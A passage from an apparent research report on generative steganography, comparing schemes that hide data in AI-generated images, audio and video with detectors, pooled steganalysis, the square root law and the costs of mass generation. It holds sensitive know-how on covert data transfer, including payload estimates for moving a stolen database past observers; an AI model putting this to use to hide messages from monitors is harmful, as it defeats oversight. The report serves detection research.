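The limit is about 1,820 bytes for PNG and 980 bytes for JPEG at quality 50. Real error-correcting codes fall short of it, but the scheme might still carry several times as much as Bauer and colleagues' scheme.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Secure Image Robust Steganography via Cross-modal Error Correction*, also try to make messages survive upload to a social network. They use a model that builds a picture piece by piece, and derive a text from the picture carrying the message to help repair the damage from compression. Yuan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure and Highly Robust Generative Image Steganography*, found that compression and added noise change the sizes of the numbers in a latent vector but mostly preserve their signs, so the signs are a fairly stable place to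 store a message.

### Robustness needs regularity

A message survives damage because it has a structure that the receiver can still recognize, but an observer may be able to recognize it too.

Repetition is the simplest example. A designer might store each bit six times so that the receiver can take a majority vote. Bauer and colleagues point out that a careless version would always make the number of positive entries in the latent vector a multiple of six. A vector with no hidden message has this property about one time in six. An observer who could recover the signs exactly would need only a handful of pictures to be almost certain that they carried hidden messages.

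The bell curve causes a subtler problem, because about 8% of the numbers in an honest latent vector lie within 0.1 of zero, where a small error can change a number's sign. Putting fewer numbers there would make messages more reliable, but the distribution would no longer match. *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography* found a similar trade-off in the models themselves. When the spread of the starting noise was increased, the average inversion error for both kinds of model was lowest at a spread somewhat different from the standard bell curve's. The paper's scheme deliberately gives up an exact match to gain accuracy.

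Tests that give different schemes the same payload show that an exact match can reduce reliability. Before Li and colleagues added their repair step, their exactly matched scheme recovered 92.9% of the bits from PNG files, compared with 98.1% for the scheme of Hu and colleagues. Hu's scheme was reliable partly because its latent vectors were arranged in a regular pattern, which Levecque and colleagues later used to detect it.

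A scheme can still be both robust and secure. A secret key can disguise repeated bits so that they look like independent coin tosses to anyone without the key. The repetition then reduces the payload instead of the secrecy. Bauer and colleagues do this, which is one reason their payload is so small. Levecque and colleagues also found that they could remove the trace in Hu's scheme without lowering its accuracy, so the flaw was a design oversight that robustness didn't require.

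Improving the receiver's side avoids the problem, because nothing done after the file is sent can weaken the proof. In Li and colleagues' method, the receiver repeatedly adjusts its estimate of the latent vectors until it reproduces the image that arrived. This raised accuracy by about five percentage points for most formats. But an observer can use the same method. It will gain nothing if the latent vectors match the honest distribution exactly, but if they match only roughly, the more accurate estimate will make the difference easier to detect.

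### What "provably secure" refers to

The phrase appears in the titles of several of these papers, but the papers differ in how much they prove. Bauer and colleagues give the fullest account. They define a security game like that of Hopper and colleagues, in which the observer knows the model, the prompt and the settings, and prove that hiding a message leaves the distribution of the latent vector unchanged. The scheme also uses ordinary encryption, so the overall guarantee holds only against an observer with limited computing power.

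Li and colleagues prove less, but use the same main step. They show that if the encrypted message consists of fair and independent bits, the latent vector has exactly the same distribution as noise that carries no message. They do not define a game or report any detector tests. Yuan and colleagues also take provable security to mean that the latent vector follows a standard bell curve. This is a sound basis under Cachin's rule about processing, but only if the whole vector matches. Levecque and colleagues criticize security checks that test each number in the vector separately, because every number can follow the bell curve perfectly while the whole vector does not.

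Mahfuz and colleagues give two results about their scheme. The first limits how far the stego picture can differ from the one the model would otherwise have made, but not how easily an observer can detect the difference. The second shows that the scheme is secure if its mixture of random noise looks like the noise used for ordinary pictures, but the argument covers only the scheme's mildest version. With 96 bytes hidden in each Stable Diffusion picture, detection rates were between 50% and 61%, where 50% is guessing. With 512 bytes, they reached 84% and 85%.

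The weakest basis for claiming the guarantee is that a scheme matches a few statistics and produces good-looking pictures. In 2023, Daegyu Kim and colleagues proposed a scheme whose latent vectors have the mean and spread of a standard bell curve. Bauer and colleagues rebuilt one version, in which the latent vectors use only three different values. Their image detectors could not find the messages, but a simple classifier that looked at the recovered latent vectors identified every one.

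Detectors that examine only the picture can therefore make a scheme seem safer than it is. *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography* estimates that, even at the smallest payload, its scheme's latent vectors for Stable Diffusion differ from ordinary ones by 0.039 units of relative entropy per number. Over 16,384 numbers this adds up to several hundred bits, and Cachin's bound gives almost no guarantee above ten. Yet three standard detectors, trained on tens of thousands of pictures, had average errors between 46% and 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Either the difference was not detectable in the pictures themselves, or the detectors were not good enough to find it.

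### Audio

Generated audio seems to hold far more hidden data than generated images do. *PRoADS* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) hides 57,344 bits (7,168 bytes) in a ten-second clip. After MP3 compression at 64 kilobits per second, the receiver misread 0.15% of the bits. The compressed clip is about 80,000 bytes, so the payload equals roughly 9% of the file.

An error rate of 0.15% means about 86 wrong bits per clip. Without error correction, almost no message would arrive intact, but an ideal error-correcting code would fix this using less than 2% of the payload. If these results hold up elsewhere, ten seconds of sound could carry about 27 times as much as a picture from Bauer and colleagues. At that rate, a gigabyte would take about 16 days of audio.

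Yan and colleagues tested reliability on only one audio model, using two compression formats, changes of sampling rate, and adjustments to the high and low frequencies. They report no results for trimmed clips, background noise or an actual upload. Trimming may matter a lot, given how the loss of three pixels affected messages in pictures.

Their security claim is weaker than their title suggests. They did not run any detectors, and argue instead that their scheme generates files in much the same way as Hu and colleagues' scheme, which had a published proof. Levecque and colleagues had already shown that Hu's latent vectors do not have the honest distribution, so the proof fails for Hu's scheme and cannot support the audio scheme either. Levecque's team worked with images and did not test the audio scheme, so nobody has shown that an observer can detect it.

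The audio tests repeat the pattern from images. With the same payload and compression, a scheme that maps messages exactly onto the bell curve had a bit error rate of 8.3%, compared with 0.19% for Hu's. Most of the reliability Yan and colleagues report comes from Hu's design, since their improvements only reduced the error rate from 0.19% to 0.15%.

### Video

There is little evidence on video. Mahfuz and colleagues report payloads of 32 to 96 bytes per frame at 96% to 98% accuracy. At 96 bytes per frame, a 25-frame clip would hold 2,400 bytes before error correction. An earlier scheme by Xueying Mao and colleagues carried 2.25 bytes per frame at 99.4% accuracy, but has no reported detection rates. A later version of the Mahfuz study, by Mahfuz, Channing and colleagues, is a workshop paper, and workshops usually review papers less strictly than main conferences do.

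The high accuracy applies only when the video model animates a real photograph. When Mahfuz and colleagues gave it a synthetic picture instead, accuracy fell to between 65% and 73%, and some videos were visibly distorted. This seriously limits the scheme for a sender who wants to avoid real material entirely.

SRNet and SiaStegNet did no better than guessing on the videos, but this was a weak test because both are image detectors and the researchers gave them the frames one at a time. A hidden message might disturb how a scene changes between frames, which a detector that never compares frames could not detect. Mahfuz and colleagues leave this question to future work and call current video steganalysis methods "underdeveloped". Their video comparison also has no recovery rates after compression, although video platforms routinely compress uploads.

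### Comparing the reported results

| Scheme and medium | Payload per file | Recovery | Detector tests | Basis of the security claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsar, images (figures from Jois and colleagues) | 369–618 bytes on average | Whole messages from original files; lost after lossy compression | Two image detectors, both at chance | Full proof against a limited observer |
| Bauer and colleagues, images | 261 bytes | Whole messages: 91.5% as PNG, 36–40% at JPEG quality 75 | Four image detectors and one on latent vectors, all at chance | Full proof against a limited observer |
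| Li and colleagues, images | 2,048 bytes before error correction | Bits: 98.5% as PNG, 92.7% at JPEG quality 70 | None reported | Proof that the latent vector matches |
| Mahfuz and colleagues, images from Stable Diffusion | 96 bytes | 95–98% accuracy without compression | Two image detectors, 50–61% detection | Partial proof |
| Yan and colleagues, ten seconds of audio | 7,168 bytes before error correction | Bits: 99.85% after MP3 at 64 kilobits per second | None reported | Proof borrowed from a scheme since detected |
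| Mahfuz and colleagues, video | 32–96 bytes per frame | 96–98% accuracy without compression | Two image detectors, frame by frame, near chance | Partial proof |

The recovery column mixes different measures. Recovering 98.5% of bits may be worse than recovering 91.5% of whole messages, because at that rate a long message will almost certainly contain an error. Pulsar's pictures also have only a quarter as many pixels as the others, and each team used its own models and prompts.

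Payloads in bits per pixel can be even more misleading. Bauer and colleagues report about 0.5 bits per pixel and Li and colleagues report 0.0625, but Li's scheme has nearly eight times the raw payload. The figures differ this way because Bauer's team divided the payload by the number of cells in the 64 × 64 grid of the compressed space, while Li's team divided it by the number of pixels in the finished 512 × 512 picture.

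Detection rates depend heavily on who trained the detector and on what data. Bauer and colleagues found that image detectors could not recognize Kim and colleagues' scheme at all, while Mahfuz and colleagues report that SRNet and SiaStegNet detected it at rates of 75% to 85%. The two teams used different models and payloads, and one or both may have rebuilt the scheme differently from the original. Mahfuz and colleagues also report many results of exactly 50.0%, which call for caution because a detector that has learned nothing and gives every picture the same answer would get that score even if the pictures contained detectable traces.

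## How well can an observer detect hidden messages, in one file and across thousands?

How well an observer can detect hidden messages depends partly on how it built its detector and partly on how many of a sender's files it can judge together. A test that is hardly better than guessing on one picture can become useful when its results on a hundred pictures from the same sender are combined.

### Training a detector

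To build a steganalysis classifier, an analyst collects covers and runs the hiding scheme on a copy of each one. This gives pairs of files that differ only in the payload. The analyst then trains the classifier to distinguish the two groups and measures its errors on pairs left out of the training.

A hidden payload alters a photograph far less than a different subject would, so most detectors first filter out the subject. A typical filter compares each pixel with its neighbors, which leaves mostly noise. Older detectors calculate a fixed list of statistics from this noise, while newer ones are neural networks that need many examples to learn what to calculate. In *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025) used 22,000 photographs to train each detector, 1,000 to tune it and 2,000 to test it.

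Modern detectors do very well when the suspect files resemble the files they were trained on. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors in *Stego Battlefield* against twelve methods of hiding pictures or text, nearly all of which alter photographs. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of stego files that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. On the larger of two photo collections, the two best networks averaged over 0.99 for hidden pictures and about 0.97 for hidden text. Training took half an hour at most, and checking an image usually took less than two milliseconds. These were fairly easy targets, since a picture hidden inside another is a very large payload.

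Matching covers with stego files is harder for generated pictures, because changing the message can change the scene. Levecque and colleagues instead paired their images by prompt, using each prompt once with a random latent vector and once with a vector that carried a message. This at least prevents a detector from succeeding just because one group shows a particular subject more often.

### What a failed test proves

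A classifier can detect only the differences that its design and training allow. If a well-known network does no better than guessing on a scheme's pictures, the experiment shows only that this network, with this training, failed to detect the hidden messages. Another network might do better, as might the same one trained on ten times as many examples, or a test that doesn't use pixels.

A detector that beats guessing on enough files proves that stego files and covers have different distributions, but a detector's failure doesn't prove that the distributions are close, because another detector might succeed. Cachin's bound limits how well any possible test can perform, but applying it requires a proven limit on the relative entropy between the two distributions, which can't be established by failed classifiers, however many are tried.

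*On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (Mallet, 2026) shows that detection can depend heavily on the choice of test. Mallet studied popular schemes that hide one picture inside another of the same size, and reasoned that such a scheme must mix two signals. Mallet then used independent component analysis, a standard technique for separating mixed signals, to reduce each image to eight numbers. A classifier using only these numbers reached an accuracy of up to 84.6%.

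The schemes could be caught even without this new test. Mallet also tried a much older approach, a conventional classifier using hand-designed noise statistics, and it was over 99% accurate. Sun and colleagues used statistics from the same family with a different classifier, and their average F1 for hidden pictures was only about 0.80. The two studies may have used different schemes and photographs, so the gap doesn't show that one classifier is better. But "a standard detector" can mean very different things, and a designer who tested only against a weak one would have reported that the scheme was much safer.

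### Files from an unfamiliar source

Detectors lose much of their accuracy when the suspect files come from a different source than the training files, a problem known as *cover-source mismatch*. This happens because noise differs between sources. When a camera records a picture, the noise in one pixel is independent of the noise in the next. Denoising software averages neighboring pixels, which makes their noise positively correlated, while sharpening exaggerates the differences between neighbors and makes the correlation negative. Both change the statistics that a detector uses to find a payload.

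Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026), in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, tested detectors on photographs from three users of the photo-sharing site Flickr, each with a different camera and unknown editing habits. Detectors trained on a user's own pictures were wrong 1% to 3% of the time. Error rates were 30 to 45 percentage points higher for detectors trained on other photographs with the same JPEG compression settings. These detectors were wrong about 46% of the time on the Canon user's pictures, even though the hidden payload was large and the analyst knew which hiding method to look for.

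Training on a mixture of sources reduced the added error to 7 points for the Nikon user, but it was still 36 for the Canon user. Abecidan and colleagues developed a program that learns to imitate the suspect's editing from 500 of their pictures, so that the analyst can process training photographs in the same way. The analyst does not need to know which of the 500 carry messages. With this program, the added error fell to between 6 and 9 points for two of the users, but remained between 24 and 27 for the Canon user. The method also assumes that all the suspect's pictures were processed in the same way.

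Sun and colleagues found even sharper drops. For one hiding method, a network's F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.03 when only the photo collection changed. Since the test set had equal numbers of covers and stego files, a score of 0.03 means the network caught at most about 3% of the stego files. Detectors could still find traces of some other hiding methods in the new collection. Scores also fell on unfamiliar hiding methods. A network that scored 0.98 on the method it had trained on scored 0.01 and 0.06 on two others.

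F1 exaggerates the loss somewhat, because it depends on where the analyst sets the threshold. A detector whose scores have all shifted may still rank stego files above covers, and a new threshold would restore some of its accuracy. But choosing that threshold requires labeled files from the new source, which the analyst lacks. *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* (2026) also reports that leading detectors fell to 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, when training and test data differed. Its own detector reached at least 76.55% across several types of hiding network.

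These experiments mainly used photographs, but synthetic images probably pose the same problem. Each new image model, or update to an old one, is a new source. People also resize, retouch and compress what they generate. An analyst may spend weeks collecting examples from one model and then find that most users have moved to its successor.

Unlike a suspect's camera, a public image model can supply the observer with fresh covers on demand. The observer can then retrain a detector quickly, as the half-hour training times show. It is harder to know which model, version and settings to copy, and a private or modified model may be unavailable. The adaptation method that Abecidan and colleagues propose needs hundreds of pictures with a common history, so it would also work poorly on an ordinary hobbyist who tries three generators in a week.

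### The length of the latent vector

Levecque and colleagues tested the 2024 scheme of Hu and colleagues by examining its latent vectors rather than its pixels. The scheme looked safe by the usual standards because neural networks could not pick out its finished pictures, and each number in its latent vectors, taken on its own, followed the expected bell curve. Levecque's team therefore ran the generator backwards to estimate the whole latent vector and measured its length.

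The length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares:

length = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₆₃₈₄²)

Each of the 16,384 numbers in an honest vector comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so each square averages 1 and the sum of the squares averages 16,384. The vector's length is the square root of that sum, so it is close to √16,384 = 128. The sum varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 16,384), or about 181. Near 16,384, a change in the sum changes the length by about 1/256 as much, so the length has a standard deviation of about 0.71 and a variance of about 1/2. Roughly 95% of honest vectors have a length between 126.6 and 129.4.

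In Hu's scheme, the length is 128 for every message and every key. An observer can't detect this from any single number, because fixing the length of a list of 16,384 numbers hardly restricts any one of them. But an observer who calculated the length for many files would become suspicious if it were exactly the same every time.

An observer who could recover the latent vector perfectly would need only one picture to be almost certain whether it hid a message. Inversion, which estimates the vector from the picture, is too inaccurate for that. When Levecque's team measured the recovered vectors, their average length was 122.5 instead of 128, and the variance in length was 5.50 for covers and 4.91 for stego files. The difference is close to the predicted 0.5, but inversion errors add far more variation than that to both groups, so their bell curves overlap almost completely.

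The test compares how likely a measured length is under each of the two curves. For several pictures from one sender, it multiplies the ratios together, so that many slight indications can add up to a strong one. The team used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 20,000 prompts from a public collection, and made one cover and one stego image from each prompt. The average errors were as follows, where a "step" is one round of noise removal:

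| Average error with | One image | Ten images combined | A hundred images combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 48.4% | 45.0% | 34.0% |
| 50 steps | 46.4% | 40.9% | 30.0% |

The 20-step results agree well with the theoretical average errors of about 48.6%, 45% and 34% for two bell curves with variances of 5.50 and 4.91. If the pattern continued, a thousand images would reduce the error to about 10%. Inversion is more accurate with 50 steps, which makes the narrower spread of the stego files easier to measure. Keeping the prompt secret does not appear to help the sender, because the test worked about as well without the prompt.

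An average error of 34% is still far too high to justify accusing anyone. The same two bell curves imply that an observer who flags only 1% of honest senders would catch 5% to 6% of those who had posted a hundred stego images, and a little over half of those who had posted a thousand. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume that every picture in a stego batch carries a message and that the observer knows both variances exactly. Levecque's team estimated the variances from 1,000 images of each kind, which leaves a typical error of 4% to 5% in each estimate, while the two variances differ by only 12%.

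The team also showed that the designers could have fixed this flaw, and that the test then did no better than chance. The result is more a warning about how researchers check their schemes than a general detector for generative steganography. Hu's scheme had passed two kinds of test, but neither measured the property that exposed it. A scheme that also passes the length test might still fail on some other joint property of the 16,384 numbers. Only a proof that the whole vector has the right distribution rules this out.

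### Weak evidence adds up

The decline from 48.4% to 34.0% follows from a general rule. If files are independent, the probability of a whole collection is the product of the probabilities of the single files. Relative entropy is an average of logarithms, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The relative entropy of the collection is therefore the sum for the individual files:

relative entropy of *n* files = *n* × relative entropy of one file

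If the relative entropy between cover and stego files is 0.01 bits per file, Cachin's bound implies that an observer who makes no false accusations misses at least 99.3% of senders who post one stego file. Over 100 files, the relative entropy is 1 bit and the lower bound on missed senders falls to 50%. Over 1,000 files, the relative entropy is 10 bits and the lower bound is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

The bound is only a minimum for missed detections, so the observer may catch far fewer than the other 99.9%. The earlier generator, for example, puts the moon on the left 60% of the time. A sender who replaces this choice with a fair encrypted bit adds about 29 bits of relative entropy over 1,000 pictures, and the bound then guarantees almost no missed detections. But an honest user could, with extraordinary luck, produce any arrangement of moons, so an observer who tolerates no risk of a false accusation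 would never accuse anyone and would miss every sender.

An observer who accepts a tiny risk of error can detect the same sender over many files. In 1,000 honest pictures, the moon is on the left about 600 times, give or take 15. In 1,000 stego pictures, it is on the left about 500 times. An observer who flags everyone with fewer than 550 is wrong less than once in a thousand, both for honest users and for senders. Over many files, the sender therefore loses the assurance that no observer can succeed. Whether an actual observer succeeds depends on whether it thinks to count how often the moon is on the left.

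For a scheme with perfect security, the sum over a thousand files is still zero. Small imperfections in such a scheme may not matter for a long time either. If rounding errors in the software added a millionth of a bit per file, the total would reach 1 bit only after a million files. The lengths that Levecque and colleagues measured correspond to about 0.005 bits per picture, so the length test alone reaches 1 bit after about 200 pictures.

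The rule holds only if the files are independent. If a sender reuses a key, as in the earlier example with two matching series of pictures, an observer can learn much more from the files together than from examining each one separately and adding up the results.

### Small errors add up too

Combining files also magnifies the observer's mistakes. Ker's 2006 paper *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, which defined the problem, begins with a criminal who hides data among the pictures on a computer. If the police judged each picture separately, they would get false alarms even on an innocent person's disk.

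Ker argued that an observer who needs to be nearly certain must combine evidence from multiple files. He thought a single file doesn't contain enough evidence for a false-alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000, unless the hiding scheme is badly flawed or the file is enormous, such as a whole film. He tested this with a crude and well-understood hiding method on 14,000 stock photographs. Even when images were filled to capacity, a threshold that caught half of those with hidden messages gave about 2 false alarms per 10,000 images without them. With smaller payloads, a test that combined evidence across images hardly worked until the collection reached a certain size. After that, adding a few more images reduced false alarms very quickly.

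Ker's detector estimated what fraction of an image's capacity held hidden data, so its score should have averaged zero on covers, which hold none. The average was 0.00018 on the stock photographs, but 0.005 or more on some other kinds of picture, such as color images that had never been compressed. That error would be negligible for a single image, but over thousands of images it is indistinguishable from the effect of a sender filling half a percent of every file's capacity. Ker found that it caused a great many false alarms in the pooled tests.

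The latent-length test probably has the same weakness. It separates a variance of 5.50 from one of 4.91, and both figures come from one model with one group of settings. If a newer model allowed slightly more accurate inversion, its honest pictures might have a variance of 4.9, and the test would classify them as stego files. As an innocent user posted more of these pictures, an observer who pooled them could become nearly certain that the user was guilty. When the observer tests single files, a new generator mainly leads to missed messages or guesses.

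Ker could remove the bias by first adjusting the detector on covers of the right type. For generated pictures, this again requires the observer to know which generator the user has. *Steganographer Identification* (2019) describes finding one guilty sender among many accounts as another form of pooled steganalysis. Methods that compare accounts with each other, like the one Pevny and Ker tested on social networks, don't need a fixed standard for what covers look like. But the first user to adopt a new generator would also stand out, for an innocent reason.

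### The square root law

If evidence accumulates across files, a sender who posts more files has to hide less in each to keep the same risk of detection. For an imperfect scheme, the total payload a sender can hide at a fixed risk grows only with the square root of the number of files, a result known as Ker's *square root law*.

Small payloads leave disproportionately little evidence. When a file's payload *m* is zero, the stego file is identical to the cover, so the relative entropy between them is zero. Relative entropy can't be negative, so this is its minimum. Near that minimum, it normally grows with the square of *m*, so halving a small payload quarters the evidence. *Locally Square Distortion and Batch Steganographic Capacity* (Ker, 2009) is named after this property.

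With a constant *c* for the scheme and the type of cover, each file contributes about *c* × *m*² bits of evidence. For *n* files with a total payload of *M* = *n* × *m*, this gives

total evidence ≈ *n* × *c* × (*M* / *n*)² = *c* × *M*² / *n*

If the evidence is to stay constant as *n* increases, *M*² can grow no faster than *n*, so *M* can grow no faster than √*n*. With four times as many files, the sender can hide twice as much in total, which is half as much in each file. With a perfectly secure scheme, *c* is zero and this limit disappears. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* notes that the safe payload then grows in direct proportion to the amount of cover.

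A similar law holds within a single file, because a large image is in some respects a collection of small ones. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested three hiding methods against four detectors on images of different sizes and found close agreement with the law. An image with four times as many pixels could safely carry only about twice the payload. In *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (2019), Vlasov describes the law as both a set of theorems about simplified models and an experimental observation, and adds that the latest practical study at that point dated from 2008, before several important advances in hiding and detection.

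The law works against a sender who hides the same amount in every file. Under the formula, the evidence against such a sender grows in proportion to the number of files, and Dworetzky and Fridrich state in *Explaining the Bag Gain in Batch Steganography* that the observer will eventually succeed. Hu's scheme hides the same amount in every picture, 2,048 bytes before error correction, so a hundred pictures carry about 205 kilobytes. At that point the length test has an average error of 34%. For a sender who considers that too risky, a hundred pictures is the limit for the account, however slowly they are sent.

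Ker points out that a forensic investigator can also use such limits to estimate how large a payload a suspect could have sent. An investigator who finds 50 unremarkable pictures on a disk may be able to rule out that they contain a stolen database, even if it's unclear whether they hide anything.

### Faster growth in recent experiments

The square root law describes how much payload is safe against a test that makes good use of all the evidence. An actual observer's detector misses some of that evidence, so the safe payload can grow faster than the law predicts. In *Secure Payload Scaling For Source Adaptive Payload Allocation*, Dworetzky, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich (2024) found that it grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.85, for collections of up to 16,000 photographs.

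They attribute this to a noticeable minority of photographs in which a payload hardly changes the detector's score. Ker's theory assumes that there are no places where a sender can hide data at almost no risk, which the researchers consider reasonable for pixels but not for whole images. They suspect that all typical photo collections include such images, though they had tested only one collection. Their result doesn't refute the square root law, because a payload that leaves one detector's score unchanged may be easy for another detector to find.

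In these experiments, the sender also used a detector to estimate the risk. The most favorable results came when both sides had the same detector. In the 2025 study, Dworetzky and Fridrich gave the two sides different detectors, chosen from three neural networks and one older classifier. They held the observer's average error at 20% and calculated how the safe payload grew as the collection increased from 16 to 4,096 photographs.

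For the more cautious of the two kinds of sender tested, the exponent was between 0.77 and 0.85 when the sender and observer had the same detector. With different detectors it was usually lower, ranging from 0.50 to 0.83, and it was lowest when the sender used the older classifier and the observer used a neural network. In that situation, the less cautious sender's exponent was as low as 0.13, which means that a hundred times as many photographs would less than double the safe payload. This sender's exponent fell even when the observer had a different, weaker detector.

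Dworetzky and Fridrich advise observers to keep their detectors secret, because a sender who obtains a copy can measure each file's risk of detection before sending it. This advice is almost the reverse of Kerckhoffs's rule.

The exponents lead to very different totals, even though they sound similar. The table shows how the safe payload changes when a sender has 100 times as many files and accepts the same risk.

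| Assumption | Exponent | Total payload | Average payload per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root law | 0.5 | 10 times as much | One tenth |
| Dworetzky and colleagues, matching detectors | 0.85 | About 50 times as much | About half |
| Perfect security | 1 | 100 times as much | Unchanged |

A sender who could safely hide 1 kilobyte in 100 files could thus hide 10, 50 or 100 kilobytes in 10,000 files. The middle figure comes from a single collection of photographs converted to grayscale. Neither study tested generated media, where the exponent could be higher or lower. An image model may produce many pictures in which a pixel-based detector hardly responds to a payload, but the test that exposed Hu's scheme measured a flaw that was equally present in every picture, regardless of content.

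## How does mass generation change the costs of hiding and of looking?

To hide more data without raising the risk of detection, a sender needs more files, which image generators now supply for a few cents each. Mass generation saves the sender little, because images were never the expensive part of sending a secret message, but it gives the observer many more files with no hidden message to rule out.

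### How many files, and at what price

In November 2026, people were creating 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, or about 570 million a day, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) gave the weekly figure as "more than 3 billion". Google publishes running totals instead. In *I/O 2026*, its chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported that the company's Nano Banana models had produced more than 50 billion images by May. He also reported that Google's watermark was on over 100 billion images and videos combined, and on 60,000 years of audio. That much audio would fill about 190 billion ten-second clips.

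These are counts of what the companies' systems produced, so they don't measure the synthetic share of online media. Someone who generates ten versions of a birthday card may send only one. Many of the pictures are probably edits of real photographs, which a strict definition of synthetic media might exclude.

Older upload figures at least give a sense of scale. *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels* (Steinebach, Liu and Ester, 2019) cites 95 million photos a day on Instagram, 300 million on Facebook and roughly 1.7 billion on Snapchat. OpenAI's users now generate more pictures a day than people uploaded to Instagram and Facebook combined in the late 2010s, but only a third as many as passed through Snapchat. These figures can't be used to calculate what share of uploads is AI-generated, because OpenAI's figure counts pictures made, while the others count pictures uploaded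 some seven years earlier. The Gartner forecast that Ding and colleagues relied on can't be used for this either, because it covers data of every kind.

OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, lists a price of $30 per million tokens (the units in which the company bills) for generating images, and gives an example of a picture that uses 823 tokens and costs about 2.5 cents. Google charged 4.5 cents for a 512-by-512-pixel picture and 6.7 cents for a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel one, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*. 9to5Google's *The Gemini app has generated 1 billion Nano Banana Pro images* describes a free daily allowance of three pictures from Google's better model and up to 100 from the standard one.

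The cheapest pictures have not become much cheaper. *New Image Generator for OpenAI API* reported that when OpenAI first sold access to this kind of generator, a low-quality picture already cost only about 2 cents and a high-quality one 19 cents. But more people now make such pictures for innocent reasons.

### What the sender saves

A sender who alters existing files needs originals that no observer can find, so pictures copied from the web are risky. A generator can supply new originals, but so can any phone camera, for free. The generator mainly saves the effort of photographing varied subjects. For example, a sender can get pictures of lighthouses without travelling to the coast.

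Explaining why the sender posted an image is harder. Qi and colleagues argue that the spread of generated images on social networks creates good conditions for hiding messages in them. As with the proofs, this holds only where people routinely share such images. They also point out that sending a small, crude generated picture looks somewhat suspicious now that high-resolution generators are common. Much of the research uses models that ordinary users have since abandoned, so a scheme that blended in when it was published may look odd a few years later.

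Access to the model is a new requirement. The schemes with security proofs need control over the random choices behind a picture, which customers of a commercial service do not have because they only send a prompt and receive a finished file. The sender and receiver therefore both have to run an open model, with the same version and settings. This also weakens the argument that the sheer number of generated pictures protects the sender. Most of the 570 million pictures a day come from OpenAI's models, but the sender is hidden only among people who post pictures from the same open model, and the companies' figures do not show how many of them there are.

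Mass generation leaves other difficulties of hiding unchanged. The two parties still have to agree on a key in private. An account still needs a history and some contacts so that it doesn't look as though someone created it for covert communication. Every additional post gives the observer more evidence to combine, and the square root law still applies to an imperfect scheme.

| Sender's cost | Altering photographs | Generating files | Effect of cheap generation |
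|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh covers | A phone and something to photograph | A few cents each, or free | Lower, from an already low level |
| A reason to post | Ordinary life supplies one | Good only where synthetic pictures are normal | Lower in some places, higher in others |
| Software | A hiding program | A hiding program and an open model, identical on both sides | Higher |
| Key exchange | Private contact beforehand | Private contact beforehand | None |
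| Accounts | A believable history | A believable history | Little |
| Risk of a pattern | Grows with the number of posts | Grows with the number of posts | None, or higher if the sender posts more |

For large transfers, the posting rate is a tighter limit than the price of pictures. The scheme of Bauer and colleagues, described earlier, hides 261 bytes per picture, so a compressed text of 300 words would need six pictures. These would cost 15 cents if running an open model costs about as much as OpenAI charges. A stolen database of one gigabyte would need 3.8 million pictures and about $95,000, which a criminal or a foreign intelligence service might well pay. But at 100 posts a day the transfer would take 105 years, however cheap the pictures were.

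### What the observer pays

A detector that examines only pixels takes little computing power to run. Sun and colleagues measured a speed of under two milliseconds per image, at which about 14 processors running around the clock could check every image OpenAI's users generate. Collecting and decoding the files would take more resources than the test itself.

However, pixel tests are often the wrong tests for generated files. The test that exposed Hu's scheme required running the generator backwards on each picture. If this took five seconds per picture, checking the same daily volume would occupy about 33,000 processors, and the observer would have to repeat the work for every model it suspected. Few organisations would do that for pictures they have no particular reason to distrust.

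Someone then has to investigate the alarms, but a human reviewer is of little use because a hidden message doesn't visibly change the picture. The only conclusive check is to extract the message, which requires the key. Investigators could once hope to guess a password, but a long random key rules this out, so an alarm about a well-designed scheme may stay unresolved until somebody searches the sender's computer.

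Searching an innocent person this way is a serious matter. How often that would happen depends mostly on how rare hidden messages are.

### A million false alarms

Suppose that 100 pictures out of 100 million carry a hidden message, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Most of the detectors in this report do worse than that on unfamiliar files. This one would find 90 of the messages but also raise 999,999 false alarms, so only about one flag in 11,000 would be right.

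In general, if a share *p* of the files carry messages, and the detector flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the covers, then

share of flags that are right = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

When *p* is one in a million, false alarms outnumber correct flags by more than 11,000 to one. Catching all 100 messages instead of 90 would hardly change the share of flags that are correct. For even half of them to be correct, the observer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about one in 1.1 million. Showing that a detector is this good would require testing it on more than 3 million covers that resemble the files people really send, without a single false alarm.

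At one minute per flag, a single reviewer would need about eight years to check every flag. Mass generation adds to this workload even if no sender uses it. If innocent users post ten times as many pictures and the number of messages stays the same, false alarms rise to 10 million and one flag in 111,000 is correct. The sender does nothing to get this protection, because other people generate the extra pictures for their own purposes.

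Steinebach and colleagues tested similar cases with a real detector. They used F5, a well-known older program for hiding data in JPEG photographs, to hide a name, a hotel, a date and a time, which is enough to arrange a meeting, in pictures of about one megapixel. The message took up roughly 2% of the pictures' average capacity. The detector flagged about a quarter of the pictures that contained the message and about a quarter of those that didn't, which is no better than guessing. F5 could fit a longer text of 1,755 characters into 71 of the pictures, and the detector missed only five of those.

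The same detector becomes far more useful if the observer has some other reason to look at particular people.

| What the observer checks | Pictures | With messages | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 million | 100 | 90 | About 1 million | 1 in 11,000 |
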